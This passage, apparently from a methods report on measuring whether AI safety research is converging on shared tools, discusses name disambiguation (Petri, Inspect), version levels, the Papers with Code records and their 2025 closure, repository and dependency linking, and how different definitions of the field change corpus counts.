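Entity resolution also has to separate different meanings of the same spelling. Several AI safety tools, including Inspect and Petri, have everyday names. Anthropic's *Petri* describes a tool in which an automated agent tests a model through simulated conversations and scores its behaviour. The name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, but the same word appears in "Petri dish" and in "Petri net", a way of modelling processes that run in parallel.

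Anthropic has connected Petri to another of its tools, Bloom, which examines specific behaviours in more depth. BLOOM is the name of an open language model from 2022, and a Bloom filter is a data structure. Converting names to lower case removes the only difference in spelling between the tool and the language model.

The competition scores don't measure how well a system would handle these names, because no spelling in the data has two meanings. Istrate and colleagues suggest using context for such cases. A simple version would accept "Petri" only in papers that also contain the tool's full name, its repository address or a citation of it. In those papers, the program could accept every capitalised mention except those in phrases such as "Petri net".

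A capital letter is not enough to identify the tool Inspect, because the word can also begin a sentence or heading, as in "Inspect the activations at layer 12". The developer's name helps identify Inspect but is less useful for Petri. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri moved to an independent non-profit organisation in May 2026. "Anthropic's Petri" and "Meridian Labs' Petri" are therefore the same tool, but a program that treated a different developer as a sign of a different tool would count them as two.

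### Version, family or method

Even with perfect information about every name, a project still has to decide how broad an entity should be. The right level depends on the question:

| Question about convergence | Level to count |
|---|---|
| Are two papers' results comparable? | Exact version or checkpoint |
| Do papers depend on the same code? | Library, with separately developed copies kept apart |
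| Do researchers work with the same tools and models? | Tool or model family |
| Do researchers use the same general approach? | Method |

Petri shows why versions matter for comparing results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and changes to make it harder for models to notice they were being tested. Mitchell reports that version 3.0 then changed the software's architecture. Two papers that used different versions of Petri used the same tool, but their scores might differ because of differences between the versions rather than between the models.

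Counting each version separately is difficult because authors often leave out the version. It also makes a field look more scattered whenever developers release a new one. If sixty papers use Llama 2 one year, and the next year thirty use Llama 2 and thirty use Llama 3, the count shows a split even though all sixty papers still use the same model family.

The labels in an existing dataset may already reflect a choice about whether different versions count as the same software. CZ Software Mentions counted them as the same, and about a quarter of the pairs it labelled correct (1,094 of 4,241) link different versions. A study of exact versions would have to treat all of those pairs as errors.

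A fork is a copy of a library that other people develop separately. Suppose a team copies TransformerLens to support a new kind of model and gives the copy its own name. The copy still shares much of the original's design, so a count of tool families should group papers that use either one together. But the copy may still contain a bug that the original's developers have fixed, so a count of shared code should treat the two as separate. A renamed library, such as EasyTransformer, is not a fork because the same project continues under the new name.

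Tools can also contain other tools. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025) notes that Petri builds on Inspect. A paper that names only Petri would count toward Petri alone in a tally of named tools, but it should also count toward Inspect in a tally of shared code. The two tools should still be separate entities with a recorded link, since many people use Inspect without Petri.

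Methods are the broadest level. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. Researchers have developed several variants, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. If forty papers are split equally among four variants, counting by method gives one group of forty, while counting by variant gives four groups of ten. Each paper might also have its own implementation, in which case all forty would share an approach but no code.

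A project can store every level instead of choosing one in advance. For each mention, the table would record the exact checkpoint or version if the paper gives it, then the library or model, its family and any general method. "GPT-2 small" would count towards that checkpoint and the GPT-2 family, while "GPT-2" alone would count only towards the family. Guessing the missing size would make the checkpoint counts look more complete than they are.

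## Linking papers to code, datasets and results

The website Papers with Code was the best-known public collection of artifact links for machine learning. Meta closed it in July 2025, so anyone using its records to study convergence needs to know how people and programs filled them in and where their coverage ends.

### What Papers with Code recorded

According to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018 and Facebook bought it in December 2019. The site offered its whole database for download as five files: papers with abstracts, links between papers and code, evaluation tables, methods and datasets.

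| Record | Example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Title, abstract, arXiv number | arXiv and conference sites |
| Repository | An address on GitHub, the main website for sharing code | Automatic matching and contributors |
| Task, dataset, metric and result | Image classification, ImageNet, top-1 accuracy, 0.844 | Volunteers, with suggestions from a program called AxCell |
| Method | A named technique, with a page of its own | Contributors |

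A task, a dataset and a metric together define a leaderboard, and each result is one entry on it. In the example, the entry is for EfficientNet, an image classifier.

Each row of Papers with Code's *links between paper and code* file pairs one paper with one repository. Three yes-or-no columns record whether the repository is official, whether the paper mentions the repository, and whether the repository mentions the paper. A program can fill in the last two columns by searching each text for the other's address or title. Of the first 75 rows in the surviving copy, 20 link to official repositories, 49 link to unofficial repositories that mention the paper, and 6 have "no" in all three columns.

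Most of these links therefore lead to other people's code. One links a general survey of deep learning for language to a sentiment analysis project. Such a link is evidence that a programmer read the paper, but not that another paper used its method.

The official label is also incomplete. The file marks the repository "oldage-paper-code-released" as unofficial for a paper on death rates in old age, though the name suggests that the author released it.

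Another column gives the repository's deep learning framework. This could help count uses of PyTorch, which authors often use without naming. But 33 of the 75 rows list no framework, and for an unofficial repository the column gives the framework chosen by someone other than the paper's authors. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced residual networks is linked to code in MindSpore, which Huawei released in 2020.

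### How AxCell read result tables

*AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla, Stojnic, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that extracts results from the tables in machine learning papers. The team built it partly because entering results by hand was laborious and led people to omit or misreport some of them. AxCell reads LaTeX source, because tables recovered from PDFs often have their cells in the wrong places. Source files existed for 94,616 of the 104,723 arXiv papers the team collected.

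AxCell first sorts a paper's tables into main results, comparisons between variants of the paper's own method, and irrelevant tables such as lists of settings. It then labels each text cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a cited model or something else. To do this, it searches the rest of the paper for the cell's contents and passes the sentences it finds to a classifier, with the name hidden so that the classifier learns from the context instead of memorising famous names.

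For each number, the program then looks for words that suggest a particular task, dataset or metric. It searches the number's row and column, the caption, the passages that refer to the table, the abstract and the whole paper. For each leaderboard *k* and pieces of evidence *e*₁ to *e*_M, it computes

P(*k* | *e*₁, …, *e*_M) ∝ P(*k*) × P(*e*₁ | *k*) × … × P(*e*_M | *k*).

This is a naive Bayes model, which treats the pieces of evidence as independent. Each factor allows for words that appear by accident:

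P(*e* | *k*) ∝ *n* × P(entity | noise) + (1 − *n*) × P(word | *k*),

where *n* is the probability that a word found in that part of the paper has nothing to do with the number. P(word | *k*) is smaller for words that could refer to many datasets, so "QA" counts for less than "TruthfulQA".

Suppose there are 100 datasets, "TruthfulQA" can refer to only one of them, and *n* is 0.2 for captions and 0.95 for the paper as a whole. If the word appears in the caption, the factor is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.802 for a TruthfulQA leaderboard and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for any other, a ratio of about 400 to 1. If it appears only somewhere in the paper, the factors are 0.0595 and 0.0095, a ratio of about 6 to 1. (The values of *n* are made up. AxCell estimates them from its training data.)

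Finally, AxCell discards low-probability results and results for models the paper did not introduce, then keeps only the best remaining result on each leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues compared it with TDMS-IE, an earlier program that read PDFs, on papers about natural language processing. They also tested AxCell on results that people had entered for Papers with Code:

| Test | What had to be right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
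|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language papers, TDMS-IE | Task, dataset, metric | 0.534 | 0.663 | 0.592 |
| Language papers, AxCell | Task, dataset, metric | 0.658 | 0.585 | 0.619 |
| Language papers, TDMS-IE | The same and the value | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Language papers, AxCell | The same and the value | 0.274 | 0.244 | 0.258 |
| Papers with Code, AxCell | The same and the value | 0.374 | 0.232 | 0.287 |

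AxCell is much better than the older program at finding the right score. Counting a benchmark's users doesn't require scores, and when scores were ignored, AxCell was only slightly better than the older program and found fewer of the leaderboards.

The last row also covers only 2,802 of the 5,406 results people had entered, because AxCell can only assign results to leaderboards already on its list. Measured against all 5,406, its recall would be about 12%.

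These scores were too low for AxCell to fill the site's tables unaided, so a contributor selected a cell and chose from five leaderboards that AxCell proposed. In tests on correctly labelled tables, the right leaderboard was among the five for 72% to 97% of results, depending on the subject and the list of words that AxCell used as evidence.

These results are from 2020, and a current language model might do much better. But a record built this way would also leave out many AI safety papers, because AxCell keeps only results for models that the paper itself introduces. If a team runs TruthfulQA on five existing models, AxCell discards all five results. It also can't record results on a new safety benchmark until someone adds the benchmark to its list.

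### Coverage and bias

There seems to be no audit of how many machine learning papers the site covered or how many of its entries were wrong. One user commented on Hacker News, a technology forum, that the site's tables were much emptier outside the most popular tasks.

The archived data support this. Papers With Code 2, a community site built on them, lists 40,176 benchmarks across 2,101 tasks, an average of 19 per task. Yet it lists no benchmarks for uncertainty quantification (2,366 papers) and only one for misinformation (1,282 papers), both of which overlap with AI safety. Some of those papers surely ran benchmarks, but nobody entered the results under those tasks.

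Authors also mainly submit to a leaderboard when they have a high score to report. A paper showing that ten well-known models repeat falsehoods sets no record, so its authors have little reason to enter it. The file of links has a different bias because it includes a paper only if somebody has linked it to code. It omits essays, as well as experiments whose code a company keeps private, unless an outsider has tried to reproduce them. Researchers have still used the site's records to measure how concentrated dataset use is.

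### The closure and the revival

Coursera says that Papers with Code closed on 24 July 2025 and that the model-sharing company Hugging Face announced a partnership with Meta the next day to replace it. CSPaper, a forum for computer scientists, reports that on 26 July users found the site's address redirecting to GitHub without prior announcement. The address later led to Hugging Face's page of trending papers. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* adds that the old programming interface was no longer maintained. CodeSOTA runs a competing leaderboard, so it has an interest in describing the loss as large.

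The Papers with Code data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds five datasets, including about 300,000 rows of links between papers and code. Its file of evaluation tables has only about 2,250 rows, probably because each row covers a whole task with all its benchmarks.

In May 2026, Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, relaunched PapersWithCode as a new site at a slightly different address. Users can submit papers, blog posts or repositories, and AI then adds the task, methods, repository and results. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), Rogge reports that the site started with the models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and had about 3,000 results after one week.

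In a Hacker News discussion (2026), he explains that AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, and that for now he checks the results himself. At that point he had processed only high-impact papers that he knew had leading results. The site also sorts papers by how quickly their repositories gain GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Its search engine covers far more papers than its leaderboards do. A summary of Rogge's *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* mentions over 110,000 papers.

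Rogge has not published accuracy figures for the agents. He checks everything himself, which may keep errors low but limits how many papers the site can cover. He also cannot see results that the agents missed unless he reads the papers.

### What a break does to a time series

Joining the old records to the new ones could create a trend where none exists. Suppose 400 safety papers appear each year, 40 of them high-impact. Every year, 25% of the ordinary papers and 60% of the high-impact ones use a certain benchmark, or 114 papers in total. The old site records a random 30% of all papers, and the new one records only the 40 high-impact papers.

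| | True figure, both years | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | 400 | 120 | 40 |
| Papers using the benchmark | 114 | 34 | 24 |
| Share | 28.5% | 28.5% | 60% |

The number of users appears to fall by about 30%, while the benchmark's share of papers more than doubles. Someone who looked only at the shares would conclude the field was converging quickly.

The old record is also uneven for papers published before the closure, because a paper from 2016 had nine years to collect links and one from June 2025 had only a few weeks. The link file doesn't show when anyone added a link, so it isn't enough on its own to compare papers at the same age. Older copies of the file would help, if anyone kept them.

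Maintenance may have declined well before July 2025. In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter who says he acquired the site for Facebook and managed its team complains that the company let it "rot". If he is right, the last few years of the record are thinner than the earlier ones because of poor maintenance, rather than a change in how researchers work.

The simplest solution is to extract the data for every year again with the same program and use the old record only as a check. A project that has to join two records should at least apply both methods to papers from the same year and measure how much the results differ. Even then, a single correction factor would probably not be enough, because the difference varies between benchmarks. In the example, a benchmark that only ordinary papers use would disappear from the new record, so the difference would be larger for that benchmark.

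### Repository addresses in papers

Many papers include the address of a repository, which a program can find by searching for text such as "github.com/". Druskat and colleagues mention a dataset by Escamilla and colleagues (2022), who extracted addresses on code-hosting sites from papers on arXiv and in PubMed Central. This method doesn't depend on a website staying open, and anyone can apply it in the same way to every year with available papers.

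An address is also less ambiguous than a name such as "Inspect", because it can only refer to the tool. GitHub normally redirects the old address of a renamed repository to the new one, so following the links could show that two names belong to the same project.

The program still has to work out what each link is for. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) sorted such links by hand and found references to 1,532 repositories, regardless of who owned them. Of the papers with these references, 422 referred to just one repository. Another 111 contained about 1,100 links in total, and 14 of these papers referred to ten or more repositories. The papers also contained 183 links to issue pages (where users report problems), 168 to individual code changes and 432 to personal or project web pages.

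Software engineering papers study repositories, so they probably contain more links to other people's projects than AI safety papers do. But an interpretability paper might well link to its own code, to TransformerLens and to a competing library that the authors decided not to use. Only the TransformerLens link identifies a shared tool they used, though a program can follow the link to their own code and search it for others.

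If a paper and a repository link to each other, that is good evidence that the repository holds the authors' own code, though requiring both links would lose many real pairs. *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers* (2020) found that many of the papers repositories refer to don't link to any repository. Repositories mostly refer to papers that are free to read, so this check works better for papers on arXiv than for those behind a paywall.

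GitHub opened in 2008, and software engineering papers rarely mentioned it before 2014. A rise in the number of shared repositories during those years would partly reflect the spread of GitHub. AI safety papers are mostly more recent, but the share that release code may still be changing.

### Paper identifiers on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has a page for many AI papers, which a program can look up by arXiv number. The page can list the models, datasets and demonstrations linked to the paper, along with its GitHub repository and project page. For a safety paper that releases a new model or benchmark, this is a quick way to find the files.

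These links show much less about who else uses a model or dataset. The person who uploads a dataset usually cites the paper that introduced it, so a page for the TruthfulQA questions would point to the TruthfulQA paper, not to the hundreds of papers that later used them. An uploader may also cite a paper only because it describes a training method. Counting the models linked to a method paper would measure how often people who upload models cite it, not how many papers use the method.

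The links also depend on how actively Hugging Face recruits authors. In his conference talk *How I automate my own job at Hugging Face using agents* (2026), Rogge describes programs that find papers and ask their authors to move models and datasets to the company's site. One author proposed uploading a 400-gigabyte dataset as a result. This helps readers, but more successful outreach would look like growing use of shared artifacts even if researchers were using the same ones as before.

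### What linked code can show

Once a project has found a paper's repository, it can look there for tools the paper doesn't mention. Python repositories often include a dependency file, which lists the packages that must be installed before the code will run. The scripts contain import lines, which load a package, and calls, which run its functions.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
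|---|---|---|
| A sentence such as "we cached activations with TransformerLens" | The authors report using it, and for what | Often the version |
| TransformerLens in the dependency file | Someone listed it as needed, sometimes with a version | Whether any script uses it |
| An import line | A script loads it | Whether the authors ran that script for the paper |
| A call that loads "gpt2-small" through TransformerLens | The script would run that checkpoint | Whether the published results came from it |

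A sentence in a paper is weaker evidence than code that the software ran, but better evidence of what it was for. If a repository loads GPT-4, the model might be the object of study, a grader or part of an abandoned experiment, and the paper is usually the easiest place to find out which. But code contains details that papers leave out, such as the size of GPT-2 in the last row.

Dependency files can list too much. Some authors save a list of everything installed on their computer, which may include a hundred packages the experiment did not use. Others start from a template or forget to delete a package they no longer use. Installing TransformerLens also installs PyTorch, so a complete list will contain both, even if the authors chose only the first. Counting only packages that some script imports removes most of these cases.

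The files can also be incomplete. If a team copies part of TransformerLens into its own repository, the package may not appear in the dependency file. Datasets and models usually don't appear there either, so a program has to search the scripts for the lines that download them. A method such as activation patching may exist only as a custom function with an arbitrary name.

Mockus uses declared dependencies to measure how much other software reuses a project, but acknowledges that they do not show whether or how intensively anyone ran the code. He also notes that his dependency data have no hand-labelled benchmark. He argues that dependencies are harder to fake than citations or stars because another project's build uses them. That is probably true for mature software, but less so for research code that nobody maintains after the paper appears.

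Repositories also change. If the authors switch libraries a year after publication, a program that reads the current files will record a library they didn't use for the paper. The program should read the version of the repository closest to the paper's date.

Code only provides evidence for papers that release it. Suppose that 100 of 400 papers use a library each year, and that 90% of those that release code declare the library in their repositories. If the share of papers releasing code rises from 30% to 60%, the number of papers known to use the library rises from 27 to 54, even though actual use has not changed. Dividing by the number of papers with code removes this false increase, since 27 of 120 and 54 of 240 are both 22.5%. The result describes only papers with code, which may rely on shared libraries more than the rest.

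### How complete the links are

Mockus's 2026 preprint tests linking on a very large scale. He combined World of Code, a nearly complete copy of the public history of software projects, with the paper indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The result is a graph, a network of items joined by connections called edges, with 71.1 million edges of eight kinds:

| Kind of edge | Number |
|---|---|
| A project depends on another project | 49,207,245 |
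| A paper has an author | 8,594,898 |
| A project publishes a package | 7,096,118 |
| A package has a maintainer | 2,451,395 |
| A project mentions a paper | 2,401,620 |
| A paper mentions a project | 1,374,026 |
| Two records refer to the same thing | 10,143 |
| An author belongs to an institution | 1,521 |

Only the 3.8 million mentions between projects and papers, about 5% of the total, connect research directly to code. More than two thirds of the edges connect software to other software.

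Mockus applied the graph to 18,247 science repositories. About 38% of them cite a paper or are named in one, and 11% are a dependency of at least one other project. Small technical choices changed these figures considerably. The matching silently dropped 8,115 of the repositories until he ignored capitalization in repository names. Including them raised the dependency results by 74%.

To estimate how many links were missing, he used the hand-labelled Softcite collection. The OpenAlex records he had searched included 147 of its papers, and 65 of those mentioned at least one open-source program. His graph linked none of the 65 to the program's repository. With so few papers, the true recall could still be as high as about 4.5%.

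In Softcite, 80 names matched at least one project in World of Code, so the programs were not missing from it. Mockus's explanation is that the annotators had read the methods sections, while his links came from abstracts, the web pages of papers and reference lists. Another reason is probably that most of the Softcite articles appeared before GitHub existed and could not have given addresses there. A search for GitHub addresses in recent AI papers should therefore do much better than zero.

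In Softcite, 19.6% of software mentions are of commercial programs such as SPSS, which have no public repository to link to. Closed models such as GPT-4 present the same problem in AI safety. A project that counts only linked artifacts would leave out both, even if many papers use them.

Two further comparisons show that the links found depend heavily on the method. Mockus collected mentions of repositories from the text around citations in full papers, and separately from abstracts and web pages. The two sources had no papers in common and shared only 28 repositories. He also matched the software mentions in CZ Software Mentions, whose own automatic links are often wrong or missing, to repositories and compared the results with those from the service ecosyste.ms. Only 95,002 (30.5%) of the 311,676 paper-repository pairs from ecosyste.ms also appeared among his. One reason for the low overlap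 is that papers often give an address other than the package's main repository.

These differences affect his comparison between software reuse and citation. For each repository, he counted the projects that depend on it and the citations of a paper connected with it, then computed Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The two pairings described at the start of this report gave the first two rows below, and later checks gave the others:

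| How he paired repositories with papers | Repositories | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper names the repository | 137 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| The repository declares the publication | 1,067 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| The paper names the repository, with links from CZ Software Mentions added | 441 | 0.14 | Not given (p = 0.002) |
| The repository has a paper in the *Journal of Open Source Software* | 473 | 0.35 | Not given |

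The correlations for the first two pairings are both positive, although the abstract describes the sign as changing between them. The second confidence interval lies entirely inside the first, so the results don't contradict each other. The first sample was too small to detect a weak correlation. Mockus reaches the same conclusion later in the paper, after adding the CZ links, but the abstract still presents the difference as his most cautionary finding.

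The last row may be more informative about linking, because every paper in that journal comes with its repository and nobody has to guess which repository belongs to which paper. Mockus suggests that this direct link is why the correlation is strongest there. The journal also covers different software from the other samples, which may explain part of the stronger correlation.

OpenAlex may soon provide a larger source of links. Mockus reports that in August 2026 it announced plans to extract software mentions from the full text of papers and connect them to repositories, package registries and Software Heritage. If OpenAlex applies the same method to old and new papers, it could provide the continuous record that Papers with Code no longer provides, but its accuracy on AI papers would still need testing.

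## Choosing which papers count as AI safety

If 60 papers use TransformerLens, that is 15% of a field of 400 papers but only 3% of a field of 2,000. Anyone calculating such a share first has to decide which papers belong to AI safety, and researchers have not agreed on a boundary.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no authoritative definition of AI safety, so it wrote its own, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*. CSET staff labelled articles by hand, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation. These are 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles. The other collections described here are far smaller, partly because the Georgetown researchers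 chose a broad definition. It goes beyond existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

### Keyword search with screening

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or author keywords had to contain a term from each of three groups:

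| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI | "artificial intelligence", "AGI", "machine learning" |
| Safety | Any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" |
| Stage in a system's life | "design", "model", "data", "train", "online", "delete" |

The last group must have excluded very few papers, since almost every AI paper contains "model", "data" or "train". The search returned 2,666 papers, which is surprisingly few for such common words, so anyone who repeats it may get a different number. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential ones.

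They screened the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383 papers, or 14%.

Because of the word "robust", the largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and one cluster of common terms includes support vector machines and random forests, which are older methods for classifying data. A count of tools in this corpus would probably rank image datasets and simulated environments near the top and include few libraries for inspecting language models. The corpus also omits most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers publish.

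A single search term can greatly affect which papers count as AI safety. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* left out "distributional shift", which is when a system encounters data unlike its training data, because researchers in many areas of machine learning use the phrase. The next study included it.

### A language model as judge

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They took 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then gave each title and abstract to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the 6,442 papers it classified as mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 3,483 matched at least one safety keyword.

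The prompt defined AI safety as technical work on making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. It listed three kinds of paper for the model to reject: papers on ordinary cybersecurity, papers that only apply AI to another field, and papers about a dataset or survey "without a novel contribution in ethics or safety". The last rule is risky for a study of shared tools because the model could reject papers that introduce benchmarks, which are datasets.

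In a test on 225 labelled papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the unrelated ones (the safety list includes "testing" and "validation"). The 91% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords. The printed list has no entry for sparse autoencoders or activation patching, so the keywords would miss a paper on either unless its abstract used a broader word such as "interpretability".

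Two people checked the language model by judging 120 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but that figure is 111 divided by 120, with no correction for chance, so the true kappa would be lower. All 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so this check could not reveal papers the keywords missed.

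The model kept 98% of the keyword-matched papers from ICLR (602 of 613) but only 53% of those from NeurIPS (1,038 of 1,970). Both are large general conferences on machine learning, so the gap suggests that their papers were processed differently. Anyone reusing the corpus should find the cause before comparing tools across conferences.

Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv, partly because authors often post preprints of papers they also submit to conferences, and including both versions would count the same paper twice. This leaves out safety work that researchers never submitted to a conference or that reviewers rejected.

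### The same papers under a narrower definition

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held from 2020 to 2025. Silva defines AI safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and puts work on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. A first pass by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set to keep doubtful cases, marked 3,172 papers as safety. A second pass with a longer prompt kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was at least equal to the paper's other goals.

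Silva matched many of these papers with Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 matched papers that they had classed as safety, barely a quarter were safety papers under the narrower definition:

| Silva's class | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Most of the difference comes from the definitions of safety. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety, while Silva assigns much of that work to a reliability class. Adding that class to safety would raise the overlap to 58%.

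Silva counts attacks on language models as safety but attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability. A team that moves from attacking image classifiers to attacking chat models therefore enters the safety corpus without changing its topic. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and part of that rise may therefore reflect the general move to language models. The rule also makes the corpus look more uniform in its choice of models, because it admits papers for using a certain kind of model.

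As a check, Silva ran a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep as safety or ethics in the first pass (kappa 0.89), but only moderately on whether that concern was central enough to keep them in the second pass (0.46). One of the study's authors labelled the disagreements by hand. Of the 30 papers the models disagreed on in the first pass, the study's model had wrongly kept 18 and wrongly dropped none.

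Silva left out workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks. This removes many papers that introduce a benchmark, though later papers that use it can still be in the corpus. When measuring adoption, losing the papers that introduce a benchmark is less harmful than losing the papers that use it.

### Reading lists, laboratories and networks

Another approach is to use lists that people in the field already maintain. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers research on jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material given to a model) and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Chu and colleagues found 31 benchmark papers by keyword search and manual checking. A search for other papers on hallucination returned about 37,100 results, most of which only mentioned the problem as background,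 so they instead selected 382 papers from four reading lists on GitHub. Such lists favour well-known papers, as they acknowledge. If well-known papers also tend to use well-known tools, a corpus built this way will make the field look more concentrated than it is.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged their earlier collection to 1,780 safety papers. They added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites. This captures research that the indexes miss, but papers from one laboratory often share in-house code. If a laboratory contributes 50 papers that all use its own library, the library looks popular even if nobody else has adopted it. Counting the laboratories that use each tool would reveal this.

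Citations can also extend a corpus. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, began with 707 arXiv papers on alignment and collected 1,679 other papers cited in them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by title and abstract. Given one paper from each group, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. When they ran it on arXiv's AI section, 4,621 papers passed their cutoff. A moderately accurate classifier therefore selected most of the arXiv papers in the enlarged collection.

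Finding papers by following co-authors would be worse for measuring convergence. Roytburg and Miller decided against using networks to find arXiv papers because it would have distorted their study of who works with whom. It would also distort a study of shared tools, since people who write papers together tend to share code. Collecting every paper that cites the TruthfulQA paper would likewise overstate how widely TruthfulQA is used.

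CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four ways to identify AI papers: keyword search, subject categories, citation-style research clusters and a classifier trained on expert labels from arXiv. The classifier did much better than the others. A similar test for AI safety would first need experts to label papers under an agreed definition.

### Work outside the paper indexes

Kirchner and colleagues also collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, three times the 707 arXiv papers they began with. They added 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 494 transcripts and 582 wiki entries. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so including the posts would lower the share of almost every software tool. If 200 of the arXiv papers used a library and none of the posts did, including the posts would lower its share from 28% to 7%.

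That collection ends in 2022, before most current tools existed. The 2026 corpus by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh includes preprints from laboratory websites, but it does not replace a collection of forum posts. Anyone who needs posts from after 2022 would have to gather them.

Web pages need different software from PDFs. Extraction programs such as Trafilatura try to keep the main text of a page and discard menus and advertisements. Ordinary sentences usually have fewer extraction errors than they do in PDFs. Tables, footnotes and code blocks are more likely to be garbled or lost, and text that a script loads after the page opens may be missing from the downloaded file. If a forum post names TransformerLens only in a code block, dropping the block loses the mention.

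The same research may appear as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper. Unless the project merges these versions, it will count one use of a tool three times.

System cards, which companies publish with new models to report the tests they ran, cause a different counting problem. One card may cover dozens of tests by several teams, yet it would count as one document. The company may then repeat most of those tests in its next card, which would look like new adoption. It seems best to count system cards separately from papers.

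Some papers use tools without naming them. If researchers at a company write "we used our internal evaluation framework", a recogniser such as SoFAIR's may mark the phrase as unnamed software, but readers outside the company can't tell which program it was. Ten papers from the company might all use the same framework, or ten different ones. If the company later releases the framework under a name, its adoption will look sudden in the counts, even though staff had used it for years. A project can at least report how many papers rely on unnamed tools, since a rise in that number would make the named tools a poorer guide to practice.

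### How a neighbouring literature changes the leader

Suppose a corpus has 400 papers, many of them on interpretability. TransformerLens leads with 120 users, while 20 papers use JailbreakBench, a benchmark for testing jailbreaks. Someone then decides that 600 papers about jailbreaks also belong to AI safety:

| | Original corpus | Jailbreak papers | Combined corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
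| Use TransformerLens | 120 (30%) | 12 (2%) | 132 (13%) |
| Use JailbreakBench | 20 (5%) | 240 (40%) | 260 (26%) |

JailbreakBench becomes the leading tool, and the share for TransformerLens falls by more than half, although no researcher has changed tools.

Even if the definition of AI safety stays the same every year, a change in the mix of papers can look like convergence. Suppose the combined definition applies throughout and papers in each literature use benchmarks at the same rates, but the number of jailbreak papers grows from 100 in an early year to 600 in a later one. The share for JailbreakBench then rises from 12% to 26%. To avoid this, a project can report each literature separately, or calculate the combined share as if the proportions of the literatures had stayed the same.

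Shifts of this size do occur. In Silva's corpus, papers on interpretability and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. If half of those papers, and no others, had used a certain library throughout, the share of safety papers using it would have fallen from 28% to 16%. The 2020 figures are rough because the corpus has only 34 safety papers from that year. The neighbouring literature is also very large. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on language model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

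### Assigning papers to subfields

To find out whether subfields are coming to use the same tools, someone has to assign each paper to a subfield. The studies above do this in different ways:

| Study | Method of assignment | Labels per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A program groups similar titles and abstracts into five clusters | One |
| Roytburg and Miller | Share of matched keywords that belong to safety or ethics | One, with a "mixed" option |
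| Silva | A language model chooses from 19 safety subfields | One main, one optional |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | One author chooses categories of risk and mitigation | Up to three |

The number of labels affects how much the subfields appear to overlap. Suppose 80 papers are only about interpretability, and 40 of them use TransformerLens. Another 80 are only about red teaming, and none use it. A further 20 papers use TransformerLens to study why jailbreaks work, so they fit both subfields:

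| Where the 20 papers go | Interpretability papers using TransformerLens | Red-teaming papers using TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability only | 60 of 100 | 0 of 80 |
| Red teaming only | 40 of 80 | 20 of 100 |
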